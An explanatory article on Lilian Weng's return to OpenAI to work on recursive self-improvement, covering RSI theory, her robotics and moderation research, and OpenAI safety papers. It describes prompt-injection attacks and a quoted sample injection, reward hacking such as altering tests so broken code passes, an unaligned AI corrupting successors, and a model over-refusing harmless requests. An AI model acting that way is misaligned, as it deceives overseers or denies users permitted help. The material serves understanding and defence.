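# Lilian Weng's return to OpenAI to lead research on recursive self-improvement

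## The return in brief, and what recursive self-improvement means

Lilian Weng, an AI researcher, left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2024 and then cofounded the startup Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In late July 2026 she left the startup, saying the job was more than her health could take. Within days OpenAI confirmed that she was coming back. She will work there on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which means using AI models to build better AI models. The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) both credit that description of the job to The Information, a technology news site.

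In AI research, a model is usually a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions more accurate. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A well-known weakness of RL is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by changing a test so that broken code passes it.

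A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line. It might change a file, run the program, read the error message and try again. The software that lets it do this is called the harness. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) defines a coding agent as the model plus everything its developers build around it, including prompts, tools, sandboxes (sealed-off places to run code) and ways to recover from failure. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, an essay from the same month as her move, Weng (2026) compares the harness to an operating system, which hides complicated machinery behind a simple interface.

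Discussions of RSI also raise the question of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers intend, including in unfamiliar situations. Some people hope that self-improving AI would find new ways to align AI, as Fortune (2026) explains, while many safety experts fear that alignment would fall behind as other abilities improved faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from the research group Forethought, describes a worry specific to self-improvement loops, which is that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

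### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's loop

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of it and thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

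Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than everyone at everything. It doesn't cover what happens before that, when a system is good at some parts of AI research and poor at others, which is roughly the situation in 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist who had been using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" since at least 2001, worked out more of the mechanism in a series of blog posts in December 2008. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he imagines two requests to a very capable AI. The first is to write a chess program. The AI uses what it knows to write the program and is unchanged afterwards. The second is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself runs on the old algorithm, it can swap in the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

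He insisted that this differs from humans improving their tools. Farming and science gave people more time and better methods, but left the human brain roughly as it was.

Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows linearly, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, those bonds also earn interest and the total grows exponentially. Similarly, progress stops being a fixed function of time, y = f(t), and becomes a rate that depends on the level already reached, dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky used this kind of equation to show why past trends might be a bad guide to a future with a new feedback loop, but he did not think anyone could solve one to describe a real AI.

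### Three kinds of self-improvement

People now use "self-improvement" for several different loops. Weng distinguishes a model that rewrites its own weights from one that improves the training pipeline or the deployment system, including the harness, and so makes a better successor possible.

In the most literal sense of recursive self-improvement, a model changes its own weights. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese survey of the field, gives the example of SPIN (self-play fine-tuning). A model answers questions that people have already answered well. A training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model favours the human answers over its own, the updated model answers the questions again, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to write new answers between rounds. But once the model writes like the human answers, it has nothing left to learn from the comparison. Saying that the model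 changes itself is also a bit generous, because it supplies the data while researchers pick the goal, the update rule and the tests. The newer *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning in a system where the weights, the harness and the solutions to a task all evolve together.

AI can also improve the training process for its successor. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, writes variants of a program, scores each one automatically and keeps the best ones. It sped up a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, according to the AI engineer Philipp Schmid's blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*. A kernel is a small program that does one heavy calculation on a chip, so the whole training run sped up by less than 23%. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project applies the same idea on a small scale. An agent changes the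 training code for a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes and keeps the change only if the model's error falls. The agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that carried over. These cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Editing the harness does not change the model's weights. In an example from Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on improving the harness around Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It looked at failed runs, changed one part of the harness and tested again. Kimi K3 had solved 69 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and with the new harness it solved 79. The gains came from better retries, better handling of running programs and a check for when the model was stuck in a loop. Such changes seem to be typical. *SIA*, a 2026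 paper on updating harness and weights together, reports that harness edits mostly improve things like parsing and retries, and rarely add reasoning about the subject itself.

The loops run at very different speeds. A harness edit can take effect the next time the agent starts, but a better training process helps only once the next model has finished training, which can take months.

### Helping researchers versus running without them

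All of these examples still relied on people to choose the benchmark, decide which code the agent could change and keep the scoring out of its reach. Whether these examples count as RSI depends on who is using the term.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet". OpenAI uses the term more loosely. In September 2026 it described its work as including progress toward RSI, while its researchers still set priorities, assessed results and decided what to develop or deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a still looser definition, which includes cases where humans do almost all of the work. Weng's work on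 RSI could therefore mean anything from building better research tools to trying to remove people from AI development.

Yudkowsky offered a useful test in reply to a commenter who said chip design was already recursive, since engineers at Intel used computers to design faster computers. He asked what would happen if those engineers had computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that computing power might double every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because a shortage of computing power was not what held the engineers back. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips, though, each faster chip would speed up all of their thinking, and the effect would be large. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate, complained that Yudkowsky never defined where a small effect ends and a "tremendous" one begins. The complaint is fair, but the test still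 works as a matter of degree. For an AI lab, the equivalent question would be how much faster its research would go if it had next year's models today.

In June 2026, Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI and was about to start work at OpenAI, saw two obstacles to recursive self-improvement (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Der Spiegel). Humans still decided which part of the code the AI should improve, and AI was not good enough at evaluating its own results. At Anthropic, AI was writing more than 80% of the code, but developers had to check it line by line. This makes each developer faster but does not let AI keep improving itself without people, because a system that cannot tell a good change from a bad one may stall after the first round.

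AIDE², an automated system for improving AI agents, worked unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions. The gains held on tasks it had not practised on, and the rate of reward hacking fell. Huxiu considers this the strongest public evidence as of September 2026 but does not count it as full recursion, because nobody has shown that the later versions are better at making the next improvement. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who cofounded a startup to build RSI, told Schlak in July that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and 50% within five.

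### Why a loop need not explode

Gains can dwindle even in a loop with no people in it. Suppose a system starts with a capability score of 100 and its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points. Its later progress depends on how each gain compares with the one before.

| Rounds completed | Each gain is half the last | Every gain is 10 | Each gain is 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
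| 2 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 147.5 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 231.9 |
| 10 | 120.0 | 200 | 1,233.3 |

After one round, all three systems score 110. The system with shrinking gains keeps improving indefinitely but never passes 120, because its gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add no more than 20 points to its starting score of 100. The system with growing gains has about twelve times its starting score after ten rounds, and the eleventh round would add another 577 points.

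Small differences in the rate of growth can produce very different results over many rounds. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from nuclear fission, where each neutron triggers the release of either 0.9994 or 1.0006 new ones on average. After ten thousand generations, a thousand neutrons would dwindle to two or three at the lower rate and grow to about 400,000 at the higher one.

He also had real cases of loops that died. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster, and it can process its own code. It gets one boost, of perhaps 50%, and then there is nothing more for it to find. EURISKO, a program from around 1981 that could modify its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes, used them to make a few more, and ran out of steam. (It also learned to fake credit for discoveries, according to Huxiu, so reward hacking is about as old as self-improving software.)

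A more recent experiment suggests that whether performance rises or falls can depend on the model used. In STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), a language model repeatedly rewrites the program that does the improving. According to Weng, average performance on the test tasks rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

The table counts rounds but not time, which matters just as much. If every round takes six months, ten rounds take five years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten rounds take more than 500 years, and even the growing gains would look like stagnation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* revisits the opposite case, a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on computers that they themselves make faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years,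 the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and by the end of year four the equations give infinite speed. No physical process reaches infinite speed. Designing, training and testing a new model takes some minimum time, and the paper proves that a loop whose rounds cannot shrink below a fixed length never reaches infinity in finite time, however large the gains per round. Such a loop can still grow faster than exponentially.

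Yudkowsky expected one of the extremes. He wrote that a process that feeds back into itself should "either flatline or blow up", since steady progress would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains and writes about language models, expects something close to the middle column. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that a runaway loop requires models to keep producing better models, each step to be bigger than the last, and friction not to build up. He doubts that these conditions will hold because agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, whereas the best human researchers get many ideas to work together. He also argues that adding more agents brings more repetition and waste.

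The disagreement is partly about timing. Yudkowsky also thought that an early AI would stall if left to improve itself, and that people would have to help it improve until its own improvements were large enough to set off further ones. Steady progress during that stage fits both views, which differ on what happens once people stop helping.

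## 2018 to 2022: robotics and content moderation at OpenAI

Weng studied social networks before moving into AI. She earned a doctorate at Indiana University Bloomington, where she researched how information spreads through networks, according to 凤凰网's *裸辞48小时后，北大才女翁荔入职OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese profile. By 2015 she was a data scientist at the file-storage company Dropbox, and her *Learning Human Dynamics with Big Data from Online Social Networks* (2015) still examined what people's online activity reveals about their behaviour. She then worked as a machine learning engineer at Affirm, a financial technology company. She joined OpenAI in February 2018, according to The Org's *Lilian Weng*.

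Deep learning was fairly new to Weng, who recalled in a 2022 OpenAI interview, *The power of continuous learning*, that she had thought of herself as a "newbie". She had started a blog in 2017 to organise her notes on the papers she was reading. She spent her first two and a half years at OpenAI on the robotics team, which wanted to teach a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube.

### Training a hand in simulation

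The team used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. Reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, too many for a slow machine that often breaks, so the team trained in a simulator.

In her blog post *Domain Randomization for Sim2Real Transfer* (2019), Weng describes a "reality gap" between simulators and the real world, which has two causes. A simulator may have the wrong values for properties such as friction and mass. It may also model some of the physics incorrectly, which she considers the worse problem, as with collisions between soft surfaces. A policy, the neural network that chooses the hand's next movement, can therefore do very well in simulation and fail on the real hand.

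Domain randomization deals with this by training in many simulators, each inaccurate in a different way. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues used it to teach the hand to turn a block. Weng was a coauthor, as was Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist. For each attempt, the simulator multiplied the usual masses by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and the usual friction by one between 0.7 and 1.3. It also shifted gravity slightly, delayed the hand's movements and gave the block small random pushes. For the separate network that located the block from camera images, it varied colours, lighting and camera positions as well.

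A policy that relies on one exact level of friction will do badly across these simulators. To do well, a policy can learn movements that work at many levels, or it can work out which simulator it is in and adjust. This policy had a memory, and there is some evidence that it learned to adjust. After it had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its internal state could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

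The reward at each moment was the reduction in the angle between the block and its target orientation:

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

Here d_t is the angle before the movement and d_{t+1} is the angle after it. The policy also got 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. After each success it got a new target, until it dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

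In simulation, the median was the full 50 successes. On the real hand it was 13, and the ten trials ranged from one success to 50. A policy trained without any randomization had a median of zero on the real hand, so randomization clearly mattered. But with it, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took three years without it. In real time, that was 50 hours instead of an hour and a half.

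The skill did not carry over very well to other shapes. After further training on an octagonal prism, the median was five rotations in a row, and with a sphere Andrychowicz and colleagues never got more than a few. Some failures came from details missing from the simulator. In one case, the edge of an object got caught in a screw hole.

### Letting the difficulty grow

People still had to choose the ranges. They guessed how much to vary friction, tried the policy on the robot, adjusted the ranges and trained again, which took months. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) replaced the guessing with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens the ranges as the policy succeeds.

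Training starts in a single simulator, set to match measurements of the real robot. Gravity, for instance, has only its normal value of about 9.8 m/s². ADR then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks one parameter, say gravity, and sets it to the lowest or highest value currently allowed. It draws all the other parameters at random from their own ranges.
2. It runs the policy there and records how many targets the policy reaches.
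3. Once it has enough results for that edge of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the edge outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the edge back in. Otherwise the edge stays where it is.

Between these tests, the policy trains in simulators whose settings are drawn from the full current ranges. By the end, gravity could be anywhere from 6 to 14 m/s² and the cube anywhere from 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide. In 2018 the typical change to gravity had been about 0.4 m/s² in each direction.

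To compare whole training set-ups, the paper uses a measure it calls ADR entropy:

H = (1/d) Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ)

H is the average logarithm of the widths of the parameter ranges, where d is the number of parameters and φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the lowest and highest values allowed for parameter i. For the Rubik's cube, H was at most −0.569 with the hand-set ranges and 0.479 for the best ADR policy. The difference is 1.048, which means the typical range had become nearly three times as wide, since e^1.048 is about 2.9.

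The cleanest comparison is on the block task, where two policies trained for two weeks with the same settings except for the ranges. On the real hand, the policy with manually set ranges averaged 2.7 successes and the one with ADR averaged 13.3. A third policy, trained with ADR for much longer and on more computers, averaged 32. The team also reran its 2018 policy, whose average fell from 18.8 successes to 4, presumably because the hand and the simulation had both changed.

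In simulation, a policy whose training ranges started narrow and grew learned faster than policies trained on fixed, wide ranges. The wider the fixed ranges, the more slowly those policies learned.

### How often it solved the cube

The Kociemba solver, which is ordinary software rather than a neural network, computed the sequence of moves. The policy had to carry them out with a robotic hand, which was the hard part because a Rubik's cube slips, jams when a face is slightly out of line, and changes shape as it turns.

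In the measured trials, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled one and much easier to set up. The full scramble had 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube, 43 moves in all. Half a scramble was 22 moves. Each policy had ten trials with the same sequence.

| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Average moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
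|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same best policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best system completed a full scramble in two trials out of ten, and never with cameras alone. Ten trials are so few that this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The scramble was close to the worst case, though, and almost any other would need fewer turns.

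The table is also weaker evidence for ADR than it first appears. After equal training, ADR added only two moves. The larger improvement came after months of further training, which no policy using hand-set ranges received. ADR probably made the longer training useful by continually giving the policy something harder to practise on, but these trials cannot separate the effect of ADR from that of longer training.

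According to the paper's contribution list, three other researchers developed the first version of ADR. Weng and four colleagues built the vision network, and she and two of them applied ADR to it. A version of the network trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulated images but by 129° in real ones, which made it useless on real images. With hand-set randomization ranges, the error on real images was 7.8°, and with ADR it was 7.5°. Randomization therefore accounted for nearly all of the improvement in vision, and ADR added little over hand-set ranges.

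ADR shares something with the later work on self-improvement, in that it automated a job researchers had been doing by hand and adjusted the training to what the learner could already do. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Deep RL*, a survey Weng coauthored with Portelas, Colas and others, covers a family of such methods. Akkaya and colleagues also connected ADR to Jeff Clune's proposal for algorithms that generate AI, partly by inventing the environments in which it learns. Clune is now a founder of an RSI startup.

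But the loop made the policy better only at turning cubes, not at designing robots, simulators or training methods, and ADR's own rule never changed. The policy did seem to learn during a trial. In simulation, later flips took about 1.6 seconds less than the first, and the policy slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory. That learning was stored in the policy's short-term memory and did not change its weights.

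Domain randomization is still in use. *Isaac Gym*, a 2021 simulator that runs on graphics processors (GPUs), reproduced OpenAI's hand experiments. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains hand policies in 16,384 simulated environments on a single GPU, whereas the cube policy needed 64 GPUs and 920 other machines. It randomizes friction, among other things, but some of its disturbances grow on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the policy performs.

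### Finding harmful text

At the beginning of 2021 Weng became head of OpenAI's Applied AI Research team, which worked on putting large language models to use. In the 2022 interview she said she was proudest of its safety projects. The team built tests of how readily a model produced hateful, sexual or violent text, and worked to make unsafe outputs less likely. Weng also helped design a way to reduce social bias in DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which had drawn only women when asked for a nurse.

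The best-documented project is a classifier that detects harmful text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), with Weng among the lead authors, describes how it gave each piece of text eight scores. Five were for the main categories of sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three were for severe kinds: sexual content involving minors, hateful text that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. Some text that looks similar was acceptable, such as sex education or commentary that quotes hate speech.

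Most categories of harmful content are rare in the prompts people write. In one sample, 0.04% of prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Paying people to label random prompts would therefore yield mostly harmless examples.

The team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier first scored a large random sample of real traffic, with personal information masked. The system then picked some texts at random, so that the data still resembled real traffic. It also picked texts with high scores, which were probably harmful, and texts with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. People labelled these texts, the team trained a new classifier on the enlarged dataset, and the new classifier scored the next sample.

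To test this, Markov and colleagues ran the procedure for three rounds, starting from 6,000 labelled public examples and adding about 2,000 texts per round, then repeated it with random selection. About 40% of the actively chosen texts were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or roughly 37 and two examples per 2,000 texts. Accuracy on real traffic also rose more with active selection than with random selection in every category.

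At the start, the team needed examples of content such as self-harm to train a classifier that could find more of it. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, generated some of the first examples from templates that specified details such as the narrator, age and writing style. Artificial text also helped with bias. An early version of the classifier had rated the words "black women." as hateful, so the team added pairs of sentences that made the same insulting remark about a group of people and about an object such as a blanket. But the classifier got worse when the researchers added a large amount of machine-written text without checking its labels.

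Training on examples from real traffic improved performance the most. The paper measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier catches most of the harmful text without flagging much else, and has a maximum of 1. On real traffic, a classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063 for self-harm. Adding 69,000 artificial examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

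OpenAI's classifier and Perspective API, an existing tool for moderating online comments, each generally did better on tests that used its own developer's definitions. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on OpenAI's test set, with 0.797 against 0.691 for hate, while Perspective scored higher on most of the labels in a dataset from Jigsaw, its developer. Two outside sets of hateful text give a fairer comparison, and OpenAI's classifier had real but fairly small leads on both, scoring 0.647 against 0.596 and 0.905 against 0.875. It still tended to give higher hate scores to text containing the word "gay", and only about 5% of its training examples were in languages other than English.

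This loop looks more like self-improvement than ADR does, because each classifier helped to improve its successor by finding better training examples. But the classifier could only score text. People defined the categories, supplied the labels and designed the training, so the loop could bring the classifier closer to their judgement of what was harmful, but not beyond it. The classifier could not have suggested a better way to train a classifier, which is the kind of work researchers now want AI to do.

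OpenAI made the classifier free for developers in August 2022. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022) described the release as an example of AI systems helping people supervise AI systems. A later version, based on GPT-4o, also handles images and is more accurate in languages other than English, according to OpenAI. In the December 2022 interview, Weng called alignment and safety the most urgent challenges in AI. After GPT-4's release, she moved on to build OpenAI's Safety Systems team.

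## 2023 to November 2024: building OpenAI's Safety Systems team

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Weng combined the company's safety work on deployed models into one team, Safety Systems. Its work included shaping model behavior, testing, content moderation and red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026). The team did the safety work for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT's voice features and the reasoning model o1. It had more than 80 people by the time Weng left, 凤凰网 reports.

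By the end of 2023 OpenAI had two other safety teams. In *Preparedness @ OpenAl*, a talk about the newest team, Aleksander Madry (2023) explained how the three divided the work. Safety Systems dealt with people misusing OpenAI's products. Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, dealt with the danger that AI systems themselves, particularly future ones far more capable than humans, might harm people. Madry's own Preparedness team measured how much AI could help bad actors and how fast that was changing. It tracked four areas: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and the ability of models to act on their own.

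Safety Systems also worked on more ordinary problems. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* cites protecting users' privacy and stopping models from giving false information as examples. Because millions of people were using these models, the team could see which attacks worked and whether a fix helped, whereas Superalignment had no superhuman AI to test its ideas on.

Madry was also finishing the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to thresholds. An advisory group with members from research, product and the three safety teams would make recommendations to the company under the policy. Someone in the audience objected that everyone in the group would work for OpenAI. Madry agreed that groupthink was a risk, and said the company was also building a network of outside testers and auditors.

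### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

A chatbot works from text that comes from several sources. The application's developer writes a system message with general instructions, the user types requests, and tools such as a web browser add what they find. Labels mark where each part begins, but models in early 2024 often gave an instruction the same weight wherever it came from. This made them vulnerable to attacks called prompt injections. For example, an attacker could email someone a message telling their AI assistant to forward the whole inbox, and the assistant might do it.

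*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024), which Weng coauthored, compared a model that doesn't rank its instructions to an operating system that runs a stranger's code with full privileges. The paper proposed training the model to prioritize the system message over the user, and the user over tool outputs.

The model has to judge whether a lower-level instruction fits with the higher-level ones. If it ignored everything below the top level, it would be immune to prompt injection but useless. For example, if the system message sets up a car sales chatbot, the model should follow a user's request to speak Spanish but not an order to sell a car for $1.

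The researchers made training examples of both kinds. For instructions the model should follow, they had a language model write compound requests and split them into parts. A request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, for example, became "write a poem", "use Spanish" and "make it 20 lines". The researchers placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message.

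They trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the instructions it should reject. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an attacker's message telling the model that it is now a greeting bot and must output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs in the attacker's message.

To collect such answers, the researchers first gave a model a warning to treat any instructions in the text as part of the data. They used GPT-4 to check the answers and threw out those where the attack had still worked. Then they trained the final model on the remaining answers with the warning removed, so that it learned to act as if the warning were always there. For attacks through web pages, they used RL to train a second model to hide instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the first.

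Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version given only the ordinary training. The biggest gain, 63%, was in resisting attempts to extract the system message. Attacks the researchers had deliberately left out of training were a better test, because a model can do well on familiar attacks by learning what they look like. These included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), attempts to steal a password from the system message, and injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness improved on all of them, by up to 34%. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the extra training, worked much less well.

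The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as the baseline on most tests. It did worse on two sets of harmless requests that looked like attacks, such as innocent questions about the system message. It also treated every instruction on a web page as hostile, a crude rule for an agent that may need to follow an installation guide. The researchers expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

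*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits the 2024 paper with the first training-based response to the problem and extends the ranking from three levels to five. This raises the number of pairs that can conflict from three to ten, all of which it tests. It also bases the training penalty on how serious a violation is, so letting a tool override the platform's safety rules brings a larger penalty than a mix-up between lower levels.

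### Turning written rules into a reward

Besides learning whose instructions to follow, a model has to learn which requests to refuse and how. OpenAI mostly taught this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and RL then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

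RLHF was an awkward way to teach detailed safety rules. In one experiment at OpenAI, some of the people ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help anyone in another country. Correcting such mistakes often means collecting the data again.

Weng also coauthored *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which describes a training method in which a language model checks each answer against written rules. The rules depend on the request. Someone asking for help with a crime should get a short apology and a refusal. Someone asking about methods of suicide should get a sympathetic refusal that gently encourages them to seek help. If asked to classify a hateful text, the model should do it.

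The researchers broke these rules into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The researchers then multiplied the relevant probabilities and rescaled the results to get the probability that the answer belonged to each of five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws in style, unacceptable, illogical, or containing disallowed content.

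The reward for an answer is then

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on people's judgements of helpfulness. Each φᵢ is one of the grader's probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight.

One of the paper's side experiments used hand-set weights of 1 for ideal answers, 1/3 for answers with flawed style, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical answers and −1 for disallowed content. The table applies those weights to made-up probabilities and helpfulness scores for answers to a user who asks how to build a bomb.

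| Answer | Grader's probabilities | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total | Total with weights 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short apology and refusal | 0.9 ideal, 0.1 flawed style | 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 9.53 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 0.9 unacceptable, 0.1 flawed style | 0.5 | −0.27 | 0.23 | −2.17 |
| Instructions for a bomb | 1.0 disallowed | 1.4 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −8.60 |

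The first rule score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.93. With the smaller weights, the polite refusal ranks first, but the bomb instructions still rank above the scolding refusal because their helpfulness score is so much higher. Multiplying the weights by ten puts the three answers in the right order, but it also makes the helpfulness score almost irrelevant, which could be a problem for requests where the quality of the answer matters.

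In the main experiments the computer chose the weights. For each prompt, a model wrote four answers of known quality, for instance one perfect refusal, two bad ones and one with disallowed content. The fitting procedure then minimised the average, over pairs of answers, of

max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

A pair adds nothing to the loss only when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. In the example, the scolding refusal should score higher than the bomb instructions, but with the smaller weights it scores 0.17 lower, so that pair adds 1.17 to the loss. With the larger weights, it adds nothing. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

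The method needed 518 hand-labelled answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. The grader also had to be a capable model. The largest one, about the size of GPT-4, judged 94% of the statements correctly, while the smallest judged 44% correctly.

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. One was trained only for helpfulness, one was also trained on safety data from experienced human labellers, and the third was trained with the rule-based reward. Members of the team produced the first three columns of results in a blind evaluation. The last column comes from an automatic check on 790 unsafe prompts in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

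| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score | WildChat answers without unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The F1 score is a kind of average of the first two columns that falls sharply if either is low. The rule-based reward had the highest F1 score, but it beat helpfulness training alone by only 1.3 points, and each figure has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. Its advantage over helpfulness training is much clearer in the WildChat results.

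But F1 gives about equal weight to refusing a harmless question and answering a dangerous one. On WildChat, the model with the rule-based reward produced unsafe content about four times as often as the one with human safety data according to two automatic judges, and about 20 times as often according to the third. A company might accept that trade if the unsafe answers were crude jokes, but not if they gave advice on weapons.

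The human-data model might also have closed more of the gap with better-designed data. Its first version refused every safe request in the evaluation. Too few of the training examples showed a refusal as the wrong answer, so the reward model scored refusing a safe request almost as highly as answering it. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to cause the problem. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals and trained the model again, but it still declined to discuss stealing a base in baseball.

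In tests on smaller models, adding the rule-based reward to a reward model trained on human safety data cut unnecessary refusals by 16%. Mu and colleagues thought it would be harder to write rules for something like essay quality. They also warned that moving feedback from people to a model reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's biases.

OpenAI's more recent safety work deals with some of the cases that fixed rules handle badly. Its *Research and releases* lists a study of automated red teaming for situations where acceptable use depends on context, and classifiers that look for policy violations in a model's internal activity. It also lists an updated Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave and is now organised around core values and human oversight.

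### The safety departures of 2024

While Weng's team was growing, many of OpenAI's other safety staff were leaving. Sutskever and Leike, the leaders of Superalignment, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment the same month. It had promised the team 20% of its computing power when it announced the project in 2023, but the team never received that much, according to reporting cited in Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

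Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, became one of the most outspoken critics. In June he helped organise an open letter and accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI replied it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found his evidence thin. His one specific complaint was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

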